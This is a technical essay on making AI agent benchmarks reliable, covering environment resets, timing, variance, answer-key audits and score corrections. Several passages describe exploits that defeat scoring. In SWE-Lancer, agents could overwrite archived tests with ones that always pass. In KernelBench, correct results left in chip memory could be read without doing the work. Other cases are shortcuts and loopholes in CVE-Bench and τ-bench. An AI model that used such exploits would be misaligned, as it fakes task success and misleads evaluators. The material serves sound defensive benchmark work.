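Even ordinary code can give different results if it depends on timing. The desktop benchmark OSWorld has a task in which the agent copies a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the setup script pressed the down key eight times, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lists this in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) among several setups that could fail on a slow machine. It changed the command that opens a file so that the script waits for it to finish.

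Every episode should also start from a fresh copy of all databases and files. Otherwise, an agent can exploit leftover data. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them without doing the calculation. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, a full reset has to cover the customer's phone as well as the company's records.

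The agent must not have access to the answer key or the scoring code. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. An agent could still list and overwrite the archived files without the password, so it could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100 percent without solving anything. The risk is lower for customer-service agents, which usually have only a few narrow tools, unless they can also run code or search the web for the benchmark's public files.

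### The websites that changed under OSWorld

Many of OSWorld's original tasks used live websites. By 2025, changes to the sites' layouts, URLs and functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Many checks looked for a particular element in a page's HTML. If the site had renamed or moved that element, an agent could do the task correctly and still fail the check.

Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the measured success of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points in that section. This looks like an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks are 28 percent of the section's 46, so UI-TARS could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all 13. XLANG Lab later measured UI-TARS at 40 percent on the whole repaired benchmark. If it would have solved 40 percent of the broken tasks, it lost about 11 points, which is still a large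 error.

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, in July 2025, after about ten people spent two months working on about 300 reported problems. Some checks now compare web addresses instead of page elements. The team also added proxies for sites that block automated visitors, replaced a few sites with similar ones, and flagged tasks likely to change again.

These repairs made the tasks less fragile, but the developers still did not control the websites. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the benchmark and found that about 10 percent of its tasks still relied on live data. The maintainers had also changed another 10 percent of the task instructions since the July release. If an agent's score rises over such a period, part of the gain may come from the repairs.

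The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), replaces the websites its tasks depend on with 31 self-hosted services, including email, banking and team chat. These sites don't change unless the developers change them, and the scorer can read their state directly. But someone has to build them, and they may lack the obstacles an agent would meet on the real sites.

A frozen release also has to specify the models that play the user and judge the results. In the official OSWorld 2.0 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the same release of the tasks, websites and virtual machine, but used qwen3.7-plus as the user, judge and agent. Model judgments contribute only 11.5 percent of the total score, so the effect may be small, but the two sets of results come from slightly different tests.

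An open model is easier to freeze in this way because anyone can keep a copy. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tests agents on a simulated workday among colleagues. It uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to play the colleagues and grade the results, a model chosen partly because it is open, which helps keep the benchmark reproducible.

### Outages, solvers, logs and signals

Even a frozen environment depends on services that can fail. OSWorld's developers once kept its setup files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked everyone's downloads when demand was high. If the benchmark doesn't detect such a fault, it counts the episode as the agent's failure. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation and telling the user instead.

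For a large evaluation, it is often more practical to repeat the episodes affected by a fault. *CoworkerBench* allows up to three tries when the agent did not cause the fault. Its results exclude the 53 runs, out of 6,000, that never received a grade. Excluding under 1 percent of runs matters little unless most of them belong to one agent.

An automatic solver carries out a known correct solution to show that the task can be done and that the reward function accepts the result. The telecom task generator in τ²-bench includes such a test. *CoworkerBench* also runs about seven deliberately wrong solutions per task. Of its 566 checks, 92.8 percent reject at least one wrong solution, which leaves about 41 that have not been shown to reject any. Running a solver every week would probably have revealed the damage to OSWorld early, since scripted solutions tend to stop working when a website changes.

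Complete logs help developers work out why a result has changed. The platform behind Gaia2 logs every tool call, state change and scheduled event. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for testing agents that learn over time, also saves the simulated time, the state of the world, the agent's actions and the grades at each step. Logs should also record the exact version of every model, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

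The simulated user needs a way to signal that the conversation has left its script. τ²-bench uses a special marker for this, and developers should count these cases separately from ordinary failures. If several agents trigger the marker on the same task, the script is probably missing a fact, but if only one does, that agent may be asking strange questions.

Developers can test each of these features before release:

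| Feature | Test |
|---|---|
| Deterministic state | Replay the same tool calls on a fast and a slow machine, and compare the final states. |
| Full reset | Run the tasks in two different orders, and compare the starting state of each task. |
| Isolated answer keys | Tell a capable agent to search for the answers, using all its normal tools. |
| Frozen versions | Rebuild everything on a new machine from the published release alone. |
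| Outage detection | Switch off a tool during an episode, and see whether the results report it. |
| Automatic solver | Run it on every task after every change to the code. |
| Complete logs | Reconstruct the final state of an episode from its log. |
| Off-script signal | Have an agent ask the customer for something that the script doesn't contain. |

### Shared control in τ²-bench

Resetting and logging an environment become more complicated when the user can also change its state. Barres, Dong and colleagues describe the telecom domain as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). This extends the model behind τ-bench to two players, the agent and the user, who each act on what they have observed so far.

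The state has three parts: the company's database, the user's phone, and the history of everything both players have said and done. On each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends a message. The code then computes

(s′, o) = T(s, a)

where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the new state and o is what one of the players observes. After a tool call, the caller observes the result. After a message, the other player observes the text. So if the customer turns off airplane mode, the agent learns about it only when the customer mentions it.

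The two databases also affect each other. Suppose Ana, the customer abroad, has roaming disabled on her line and in her phone's settings. The agent can enable roaming on the line but can't see or change the phone, while Ana can change the phone's setting but can't access her line's record. Her mobile data works only after both changes, and the agent has to work out from her reports which one is still missing.

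### Removing the user or supplying the plan

An agent can fail a telecom task because it doesn't find the fault or because it can't guide the customer through the repair. Barres, Dong and colleagues compared three modes to distinguish these problems:

| Mode | Who operates the phone | What the agent gets besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The customer | Nothing |
| No-User | The agent | A ticket describing the problem and what counts as solving it |
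| Oracle Plan | The customer | Every tool call needed for the solution, by either player |

In the No-User example, the agent repairs John Smith's phone with eight tool calls. It looks up John's records and reads the phone's status, then turns off airplane mode and reseats the SIM card. In the default example of the same repair, the agent makes one tool call and sends seven messages, while John makes four tool calls.

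In 2025, moving from No-User to Default mode lowered pass^1 by 18 points for gpt-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Their Default scores were 34 and 42 percent, which implies roughly 52 and 67 percent without a user. Both modes used the same tasks, policy and test of success, so harder faults can't explain the drop. The drop shows that guiding a user was a serious problem for these models, separate from diagnosing the phone.

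However, the drop has several causes. The ticket gives the agent the customer's name, phone number and definition of success, all of which it would otherwise have to ask for. The No-User agent also sees every line of the phone's status report, including the one showing the invalid SIM card, which John didn't mention at first.

Removing the simulated customer also removes the simulator's errors. In the annotation study, about 6 percent of telecom conversations with gpt-4.1 had a critical simulator error. If the agent would otherwise have solved all of those tasks, these errors would account for a third of its 18-point drop. However, the No-User agent has to choose among 30 additional tools, which may lower its score and make the effect of communication look smaller than it is.

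An intermediate mode, in which the agent receives the full ticket but the customer still operates the phone, would separate some of these effects. Comparing it with Default would show how much performance drops when the agent has to get the information itself, and comparing it with No-User would show how much performance drops when the agent has to act through another person. Replacing the simulated customer with a simple program that carries out any clearly named step would also remove most simulator errors.

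Oracle Plan mode gives the agent a plan, so it no longer has to diagnose the problem but still has to communicate with the user. The plan helped o4-mini more than gpt-4.1. Adding text can also lower scores. A more detailed policy, with a workflow for each kind of problem, slightly helped both models in the other two modes but hurt both when they already had the plan. A suggested explanation is that two sets of directions confused the models.

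The gap also narrowed on longer tasks, from 30–40 points to under 20. Default scores were close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions, so they had little room to fall, and the narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that communication matters less on those tasks. At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4.6 later failed fewer than 1 percent of telecom episodes, so having to guide a customer can hardly have lowered its score.

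### Events that happen while the agent works

In τ²-bench, nothing changes until the agent or the customer acts. Several newer environments also have a clock. In one Gaia2 task, the agent asks some colleagues who will order a cab, and must order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. An agent can therefore fail by taking the right action at the wrong time, so the benchmark needs a rule for how much time passes while the model generates a response.

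*Realtime-Bench* (2026) defines the time of an action as

t_act = t_obs + Δt

where t_obs is the time of the observation that led to it and Δt is the delay. With a wall clock, Δt is the model's real response time. With a paused clock it is zero, and with a token clock it depends on how many tokens, or pieces of words, the model generates. *CoworkerBench* uses a fixed delay of 30 simulated seconds for every model turn.

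In this invented example, the agent has 180 seconds to answer a message. It needs four turns and generates 5,000 tokens in each. The token clock counts 100 tokens as one second.

| Clock | Quiet server, 40 real seconds per turn | Busy server, 60 real seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | 160 seconds, on time | 240 seconds, late |
| Paused clock | 0 seconds, on time | 0 seconds, on time |
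| Token clock | 200 seconds, late | 200 seconds, late |
| Fixed delay | 120 seconds, on time | 120 seconds, on time |

A wall clock measures the delay that a real user would experience, but the score then depends on how busy the provider's servers are. A paused clock or a fixed delay gives the same result on any server, but hides the delay that a model's long reasoning would cause. A token clock penalizes long reasoning but not slow hardware, so it also gives the same result on any server.

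Whether a model's response time counts as simulated time can decide the result. Gaia2 counts it. On the timed tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.0 percent when response time counted and 34.4 percent when it didn't. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.1 and 26.7 percent. Froger and colleagues reported both scores, which shows how much of a failure comes from slowness. To keep outages from making an agent late, they pause the simulation during each response and then add a matching amount of time. The clock also stops between turns while the agent waits for the user, according to *ARE*.

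Their verifier checks timed actions against a tolerance window around the expected time. A narrow window will fail an agent for a harmless delay, while a wide one may accept an agent that ordered the cab without waiting. The task writer must base the window on how much a delay would affect the user.

Sometimes only the order of events matters. In one *CoworkerBench* task, the agent works for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. In three attempts at its highest reasoning effort, the model Astra 6.2 passed once and made the offer too early twice. In one of the two failed attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the judge still failed it because the advertiser had already received the email. A check of the final schedule would have missed the mistake.

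*CoworkerBench* also lets a simulated colleague act only when something the agent does reaches them or when the task's script calls for it. The same agent actions at the same simulated times therefore trigger the same scripted events. The colleagues' words still vary, because a language model writes most of them. After each run, a program checks that the scripted events happened as written. If they did not, the run doesn't count.

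Other benchmarks leave timing out of the score. In 10 of its 108 tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* can send the agent a relevant email or chat message while the agent is working, then checks whether the final result takes the message into account. Checking the final result makes grading simpler and allows any sensible order of work. But the developer must make sure that the message arrives before a fast agent finishes, or the episode won't test whether the agent responds to it.

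Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure delays in more detail. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests agents on games that keep running while they decide. It measures the model's response time separately from the age of the action, which also includes any wait before the action takes effect. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests agents that operate graphical interfaces and distinguishes missed changes, decisions based on outdated information, and actions that arrive too late. For example, if the fare for Sophia's flight rose during a conversation, her agent might never see the new fare, see it only after committing to the purchase, or send a correct booking just after the old fare expired.

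### Separating the causes of run-to-run variation

Even without a clock, the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. One cause is that the agent's and the customer's words are sampled randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero a model should always choose the most likely next token. Another cause is that the model or a tool may fail to respond.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make runs identical. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero except for reasoning models that don't offer the setting. The results still varied considerably. One reason is that servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. This can change one word, which then changes the rest of the conversation.

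One measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always passes or always fails gets 1, and one that passes four times out of five gets 0.36. With only five runs per task, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that passes each run with probability one half should get 0 but will average 0.2.

This measure doesn't show whether the agent, the customer or the service caused the variation. To find out, a developer can make one source random at a time. For each setting, they can calculate how often two runs of the same task end differently:

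d = c(n − c) / C(n, 2)

where n is the number of runs and c is the number of successes. With 7 successes in 10 runs, 21 of the 45 possible pairs differ, so d is about 0.47. The developer then averages d over tasks. These results are invented:

| Agent | Simulated customer | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | Normal temperature | 0.24 |
| Normal temperature | Temperature zero | 0.18 |
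| Temperature zero | Normal temperature | 0.14 |
| Temperature zero | Temperature zero | 0.06 |

The last row shows the variation that remains without deliberate sampling, which comes from rounding and unnoticed faults in the service. Sampling by the agent adds 0.12 to this, and sampling by the customer adds 0.08. Together with the last row, these add up to 0.26, more than the total of 0.24, because both kinds of sampling can affect the same tasks.

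The developer should also compare the success rates in the four settings. If the customer at temperature zero is unusually clear, the agent will pass more often, which alone may lower d. If the agent is a reasoning model without a temperature setting, the developer can run only the first two rows, which still show how much the customer's sampling contributes.

Testing the effect of service faults requires a fifth setting, in which a program makes calls fail at random while both models run normally. Real faults may be too rare to study directly, and they are more likely to occur in long episodes, which agents already fail more often. Rabanser and colleagues used a fault probability of 20 percent and found that most models coped well. If faults at that rate lowered an agent's success rate by 6 points and the effect were proportional, a real fault rate of 1 percent would lower it by about 0.3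 points.

With 40 tasks and 10 runs per setting, the design takes 2,000 episodes. τ²-bench cost $0.145 per episode with GPT-4.1 in both roles, so 2,000 episodes at that rate would cost about $290. The developer should mix the settings together and spread the runs over several days, so that a temporary problem with the provider's service isn't mistaken for an effect of the temperature.

How to handle the variation depends on its source. Variation from the agent is part of what pass^k should measure. Variation from the simulated customer is useful when it reflects different ways of phrasing a request, but if it comes from the simulator's mistakes, the simulator should be improved. More runs reduce the effect of both kinds of variation on the average score. Lattimer and colleagues ran the retail tasks of τ-bench ten times after resampling showed that scores on 115 tasks were unstable. However,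 adding runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 115 tasks.

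## Auditing a finished benchmark and correcting its scores

In one retail task from the original τ-bench, a customer wants to exchange an e-reader for one of the same type with a 7-inch screen. In the answer key, the agent exchanges the e-reader for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent that sends the 7-inch model fails every time the test is run. To find such faults, someone has to audit the finished benchmark by running agents on it, deciding which scores are wrong, and tracing each wrong score to its cause.

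### How to run an audit

The auditor should start with agents whose scores are easy to predict. A silent agent and an agent that refuses every request should pass very few tasks, and the auditor should examine each task they pass. A solver that carries out the answer key should pass every task.

Answer keys can be wrong even when the solver gets a perfect score, because a solver that performs the annotated actions will match the expected database even if those actions break the policy, as long as the tools accept them. The auditor should also check the keys against simple policy rules written in code. One rule could flag exchanges where the old and new item numbers are the same, and another could flag compensation certificates issued without a change or cancellation. In τ-bench, these two rules would have caught three retail tasks and two airline tasks.

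The auditor then runs several strong agents from different developers, along with a weak one. If four strong agents attempt a task five times each and never pass, their average success rate on it is probably below 14 percent. If the same agents pass most other tasks, the auditor should read the transcripts, although the task may just be hard. The auditor should also check tasks that the weak agent passes and the strong agents fail, because the strong agents may be following a rule that the answer key contradicts.

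Tasks that every agent passes can contain shortcuts. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could reach that server directly from the same network. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10 points.

The auditor should add a random sample of the remaining tasks, since a fault that ruins half the runs can look like ordinary difficulty. Two people then read the transcripts without seeing the scores, and decide from the customer's request, the policy and the records whether the agent succeeded. Where their verdict differs from the score, or the agent never had a fair chance, they look for the cause:

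| Question for the reviewer | If yes, the fault is in | What to rerun after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Did a tool, a reset or the scoring program malfunction? | The code | New episodes, or only the scoring if nothing else was affected |
| Did the simulated user break a clear instruction? | The simulator | New episodes |
| Could two careful people playing this customer give different answers that affect the records? | The user instruction | New episodes |
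| Do two rules conflict, or does a rule allow something its author meant to forbid? | The policy | New episodes |
| Does the key break a clear rule, or leave out a permitted outcome? | The answer key | Only the scoring, using stored episodes |

The e-reader task has a clear instruction and a clear policy, so its fault is in the answer key. Some tasks have several faults, and the reviewer should record all of them. After the corrections, the auditor reruns the trivial agents and the solver, then tests the new version with an agent whose transcripts nobody used in the audit.

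As a partial audit for the original release, Yao and colleagues read one GPT-4o transcript for each of the 115 retail tasks, 40 of which the agent had failed. They attributed four failures to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction, which they corrected, and the other 36 to the agent. Later auditors found many more faults in the retail tasks, so reading one transcript per task from a single agent is not enough.

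### The checklist of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues drew up their checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. It has parts on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. These are the main items for a customer-service benchmark:

| Part | What the developer should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Task validity | The instructions specify tool versions. External services stay available, and the test stops if one fails. Old data is cleared between tasks, agents can't reach the answers, and the environment is frozen. Someone has verified the setup and answer keys, provided a solver, and investigated odd results in trial runs. |
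| Outcome validity | Text checks accept equivalent wording, notice words such as "not", and can't be passed by guessing or listing every answer. State checks accept every correct outcome, cover unrelated records, and require more than a trivial change. Any judge has measured accuracy and resists manipulation. |
| Reporting | The data and code are public, with precautions against leaks into training data. The report defines the ability being tested, estimates the effect of known flaws, and includes statistical uncertainty, baselines and advice on interpretation. |

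Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The reporting on eight did not mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

The auditors measured the effect of each new flaw they found. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input data but not the data's shape or memory layout. WebArena's scores were 1.4 to 5.2 points too high, partly because its language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". CVE-Bench counted one kind of database attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the command had not run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

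A benchmark earns one point for each checklist item it satisfies, and its result is the average over the items that apply to it. That average is a poor guide to whether the benchmark's scores can be trusted. Agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's tests and score 100 percent without solving a task, so its scores would have been invalid even if it had satisfied every other item. Assessors can also wrongly mark an item as satisfied, as Zhu and colleagues did with τ-bench's answer keys. The checklist is most useful as a list of experiments to run.

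### Amazon's corrections to τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, released their corrected airline and retail tasks as τ-Bench Verified in December 2025. Besides adding missing details to instructions, they list 24 airline and 18 retail corrections to the expected actions, which have quite different effects on a score based on the final database:

| Effect of the correction | Airline | Retail |
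|---|---|---|
| Requires different final records | 18 | 8 |
| Accepts additional final records | 3 | 2 |
| Changes only look-ups, calculations or the route to the same outcome | 3 | 8 |

The corrections in the last row should hardly affect scores. Those that do matter include fixes to three retail keys that called for exchanging an item for itself and two airline keys that called for issuing certificates the policy forbids. Five airline keys called for cancelling a booking before the agent had checked that it was eligible or the customer had decided. Four others left out a booking, change or cancellation that the corrected keys require.

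Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these faults capped scores at about 70 percent on airline tasks and 92 percent on retail tasks. Anthropic's results fit the airline estimate well. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70 percent on τ²-bench before Anthropic fixed the airline tasks, and Opus scored about 10 points higher than Sonnet afterward.

Cuadron and colleagues tested three agents on both versions, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated customer and three runs per task:

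| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first in airline after the tasks were corrected. The original order was weak evidence of which agent was better, because only 6 points separated the three agents, and chance could easily produce that gap with 50 tasks. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5's lead of about 20 points over Qwen is probably real, but its 7-point lead over Claude may be due to chance. The top two agents in retail also swapped places, and they are less than a point apart on the corrected tasks.

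Correcting the faulty answer keys cannot explain all of GPT-5's 33.6-point gain. If the keys had capped the score at 70 percent, correcting them could add at most 30 points. The rest must be due to clearer instructions, chance or a slightly wrong estimate of the cap.

The faults also affected Cuadron and colleagues' test of SABER, a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it. SABER raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but only 3.1 points on the corrected ones. For the other two agents, it helped more on the corrected tasks.

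Some corrections may have introduced new faults. In one airline task, a customer has two flights on the same day, and the original key cancels a particular one. The corrected key contains only look-ups, because the agent should first ask which flight to cancel. But if the customer then chooses a flight and the agent properly cancels it, the database won't match the key, while an agent that does nothing now passes.

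An auditor should rerun the trivial agents after every round of fixes, because the fixes may not lower those agents' scores. Of the 24 airline corrections, four add a database change where the original key had none, and four remove every change from the key. The silent agent would probably lose four tasks and gain four, leaving its score close to the original 38 percent.

### Princeton's 26-task subset

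Princeton HAL removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which the project uses for its main results, keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The other 24 have faulty answer keys, ambiguous descriptions or impossible dates. HAL's page refers readers to the paper by Cuadron and colleagues, so the two audits, which both arrive at the number 24, are not independent.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* gives results for the full set, so the effect of the exclusions is easy to see. Each page lists 13 agents:

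| | All 50 tasks | 26 remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Average score | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

If the same 13 agents are on both pages, their average score on the excluded tasks was

(50 × 44.4 − 26 × 62.0) / 24 ≈ 25 percent.

The gap between the best and worst agent also widened, from 37.5 to 51 points, which makes the agents easier to tell apart.

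Excluding tasks is quick and can't introduce a wrong correction, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Complicated tasks give an annotator more chances to make a mistake, so the excluded tasks may be harder than average even with correct keys. One of the tasks that Cuadron and colleagues repaired requires the agent to split a booking between several reservations because each can use only one certificate. If a benchmark drops such tasks, some of the rise in scores comes from an easier test. The averages above can't show how much, because a wrong key and a hard task both lower scores.

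A smaller set also gives less precise results. With one run per task, a score of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points on 50 tasks and 18 points on 26. Dropping tasks is a reasonable temporary measure, but repairing them is better if the benchmark is meant to cover the whole job. Until it repairs them, the developer should publish how many bookings, changes, cancellations and refusals the set contained before and after tasks were dropped.

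### The fixes in τ³-bench

Sierra repaired its tasks for τ³-bench in March 2026. According to its code repository, Sierra made more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains. Sierra names Anthropic among the outside contributors.

Sierra described the corrections in a note, *τ³-Bench: Fixing Airline + Retail* (February 2026). According to *Τ-bench*, an online encyclopedia article that summarizes the note, Sierra fixed 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. Some had answer keys that contradicted the policy. Others named payment methods missing from the customer's record or didn't tell the customer what to do if a search found nothing. Sierra also closed loopholes that had let agents reach the expected state by an unintended procedure.

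On the models that Sierra reran, airline pass^1 rose by about 14 to 20 points, and retail results ranged from a small drop to a gain of 5.5 points. Closing a loophole should lower the score of an agent that relied on it, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the fix was bad.

Other benchmarks have needed repairs on a similar scale. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine had broken because outside software or services changed, and eight gave the agent too little memory, time or other resources to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its test expected Spark SQL. The largest gain in an agent's score was 12.1 points, and after the repairs each task was solved by at least one agent.

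### Estimating the true success rate

A developer who can't repair a benchmark immediately can still estimate how far its scores are off. The formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge reports applies to any scoring rule, and the developer can solve it for the true rate. If p is the observed score, s the true success rate, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, then

s = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

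For an observed score of 70 percent, a false-pass rate of 5 percent and a false-fail rate of 12 percent,

s = (0.70 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.12) = 0.65 / 0.83 ≈ 0.78.

The formula corrects only scoring mistakes. If the simulated customer hangs up before the agent can finish, 0 is the correct score for that episode, and the formula does not change it.

The accuracy of the result also depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. Suppose a reviewer estimated b from 100 successful episodes, 12 of which the benchmark had scored as failures. The 95 percent interval for b runs from about 7 to 20 percent, which puts the true success rate between 74 and 87 percent. Uncertainty in p and a would widen that range. If a and b add up to nearly 1, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless. A result above 100 percent or below zero usually means that the error rates came from different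 agents or tasks.

The most serious mistake is using the same error rates for every agent. The formula then multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, here 1/0.83, so it cannot change the ranking. But error rates can differ between agents. Suppose agent A scores 70 percent with the rates above, while agent B scores 68 percent but has a false-fail rate of 20 percent because it often finds valid solutions that the answer keys omit. B's true success rate is 0.63 / 0.75 = 84 percent, 6 points above A's. With A's error rates, the estimate for B would be only 76 percent, and B would still rank below A.

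The developer can avoid borrowed rates by reviewing a random sample of each agent's passes and failures. If u is the share of passes that were undeserved and w is the share of failures that were really successes, then

s = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)w.

In agent A's case, about 1.5 percent of the passes and 31 percent of the failures would be wrong, which again gives a corrected score of 78 percent. At this score, the reviewers should spend most of their time on the failures, because the failures contain nearly all the errors. They still need to read some passes, because another benchmark may have many more false passes.

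### The effect on pass^k

Simulator errors need their own calculation. If a critical error strikes 12 percent of runs, always causes a failure, and is independent from run to run, a perfect agent gets

pass^k = 0.88^k

which is 88 percent for k = 1, about 60 percent for k = 4 and 36 percent for k = 8. For any other agent, the same assumptions mean that its true pass^k is the observed value divided by 0.88^k. An observed pass^4 of 45 percent would become 75 percent.

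Barres and colleagues measured the 12 percent error rate for retail in τ²-bench, but the assumption of independence is doubtful because some scripts are much harder to follow than others. If half the tasks had an error rate of 24 percent and the rest had none, the average would still be 12 percent, but a perfect agent's pass^4 would be 67 percent and its pass^8 would be 56 percent. Dividing these scores by 0.88^k would overcorrect them, giving a pass^8 of about 155 percent.

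An error rate measured with one agent may not apply to another. In telecom, the simulated customer made a critical error in 6 percent of conversations when GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. If that rate applied to every agent and each error caused a failure, no agent could score above 94 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3 percent. The errors in the earlier study happened when the agent offered to transfer the customer to a human. An agent that can repair the phone seldom needs to offer a transfer, so its simulated customer has few chances to make that mistake.

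### Fifty tasks and scores near the ceiling

Even with perfect scoring, 50 tasks give only a rough estimate of how an agent would do on similar tasks. For a score of 80 percent with one run per task, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.057

so the 95 percent margin is about 11 points either way. Four runs per task reduce the margin to about 5.5 points if every task has the same 80 percent chance of success. If the agent always passes 40 tasks and always fails 10, the extra runs don't reduce it at all. Real results lie somewhere in between. Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps, because a hard task affects both.

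The faults that remain after an audit matter more as scores rise. If three retail tasks had wrong answer keys, so that every correct agent failed them, they would account for about 7 percent of GPT-4o's failures in 2024 but about a third of the failures of an agent that scores 92 percent.

Some domains are already near that point. Sierra says leading models routinely pass 80 percent on airline, retail and telecom, and Stanford's AIMS lab marks τ²-bench as saturated. Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* with 79.9 percent on October 29, 2026. The table combines that airline score with Claude Opus 4.6's retail and telecom scores from February 2026, the best banking score in May, and the task counts from EvalScope's *tau3_bench*. The last column shows how many tasks with wrong keys could explain all of the agent's failures.

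| Domain | Tasks | Score | Value of one task | Wrong keys that could explain every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 79.9% | 2.0 points | 10 |
| Retail | 114 | 91.9% | 0.9 points | 9 |
| Telecom | 114 | 99.3% | 0.9 points | 1 |
| Banking | 97 | 37.4% | 1.0 point | 61 |

On telecom, a new model has little room to improve on Opus 4.6's score, and a single wrong answer key could put it behind. The original airline tasks could plausibly have had ten wrong keys, since Sierra corrected 27 of those tasks. Anyone interpreting an airline score near 80 percent therefore needs to know whether it came from the original or the corrected tasks.

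Banking scores can still rise a long way. One known fault, a check that required an exact match on an optional text field, affected eight of the 97 tasks and could explain at most 13 percent of the best agent's failures. Agents are also inconsistent in this domain. When Sierra released it, the best model had a pass^1 of 25.5 percent and a pass^4 of 9.3 percent. A developer who wants to measure progress will learn more from these tasks than from small score differences in telecom.

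### Whether audits favor strong models

Auditors often start with the failures of strong agents, because a strong agent is more likely to have been right. This can bias the results even if every correction is right. Suppose agents A and B each solve 80 of 100 tasks, but wrong answer keys mark 10 of each agent's correct solutions as failures, on different tasks. Both score 70. An auditor who reads only A's failures will raise A to 80 and leave B at 70.

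Model developers have the best access to their own models' failures and an obvious interest in fixing the benchmark faults that cause them. Anthropic contributed to the fixes in τ³-bench, and Z.AI, another model developer, contributed to 11 of the 28 task fixes in Terminal-Bench. This doesn't suggest that the fixes are wrong, and the benchmarks would be worse without them. But there is a risk that nobody looks as hard for faults that hurt other developers' models, or for tasks that a developer's own model passes when it should fail.

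However, a larger gain for the stronger agent does not prove bias, because an agent can lose a pass to a wrong key only on a task it solves. If 20 percent of successful episodes are wrongly failed, correcting the keys adds 18 points for an agent that solves 90 percent of the tasks and 10 points for one that solves 50 percent.

Dividing each agent's gain by its corrected score gives a rough check on whether differences in ability alone explain the differences in gain. If they did, the resulting figures would be about equal. In the airline results of Cuadron and colleagues, they are 43 percent for GPT-5, 29 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for Qwen. The original keys may have penalized GPT-5 disproportionately, perhaps because it followed rules that the keys contradicted, or the revisions may have favored it for some other reason. Selective review of GPT-5's failures is an unlikely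 explanation, because the reviewers went through every task by hand.

To limit bias, the auditor can read equal numbers of passes and failures from several developers' agents, with the agents' names hidden. The auditor should cite the policy or instruction that justifies each correction, so that a competitor can challenge it. If the audit changes the ranking, the auditor should publish the ranking with and without the corrections that only one developer proposed.

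### What a report must state

A benchmark's name no longer identifies which version of the test was run. Sierra's repository is still called tau2-bench, although its current release is τ³-bench. OpenRouter reports its airline score under the older name, but the score is well above the 70 percent cap that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the uncorrected tasks, so the tasks may include some of the fixes. The company that serves a model can also affect its score, and OpenRouter runs the benchmark mainly to compare companies that serve the same model.

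This table shows what a complete report could contain, with invented results:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and task set | τ³-bench 1.0.0, airline, all 50 tasks, no local changes |
| Agent | Exact model version, provider, reasoning setting and system prompt, with a limit of 100 messages |
| Simulated user | Exact model version, default guidelines, temperature zero |
| Runs and scores | 8 runs per task, pass^1 of 74%, pass^4 of 58% |
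| Sampling error | 95% interval for pass^1 of 64 to 84%, treating the tasks as a sample |
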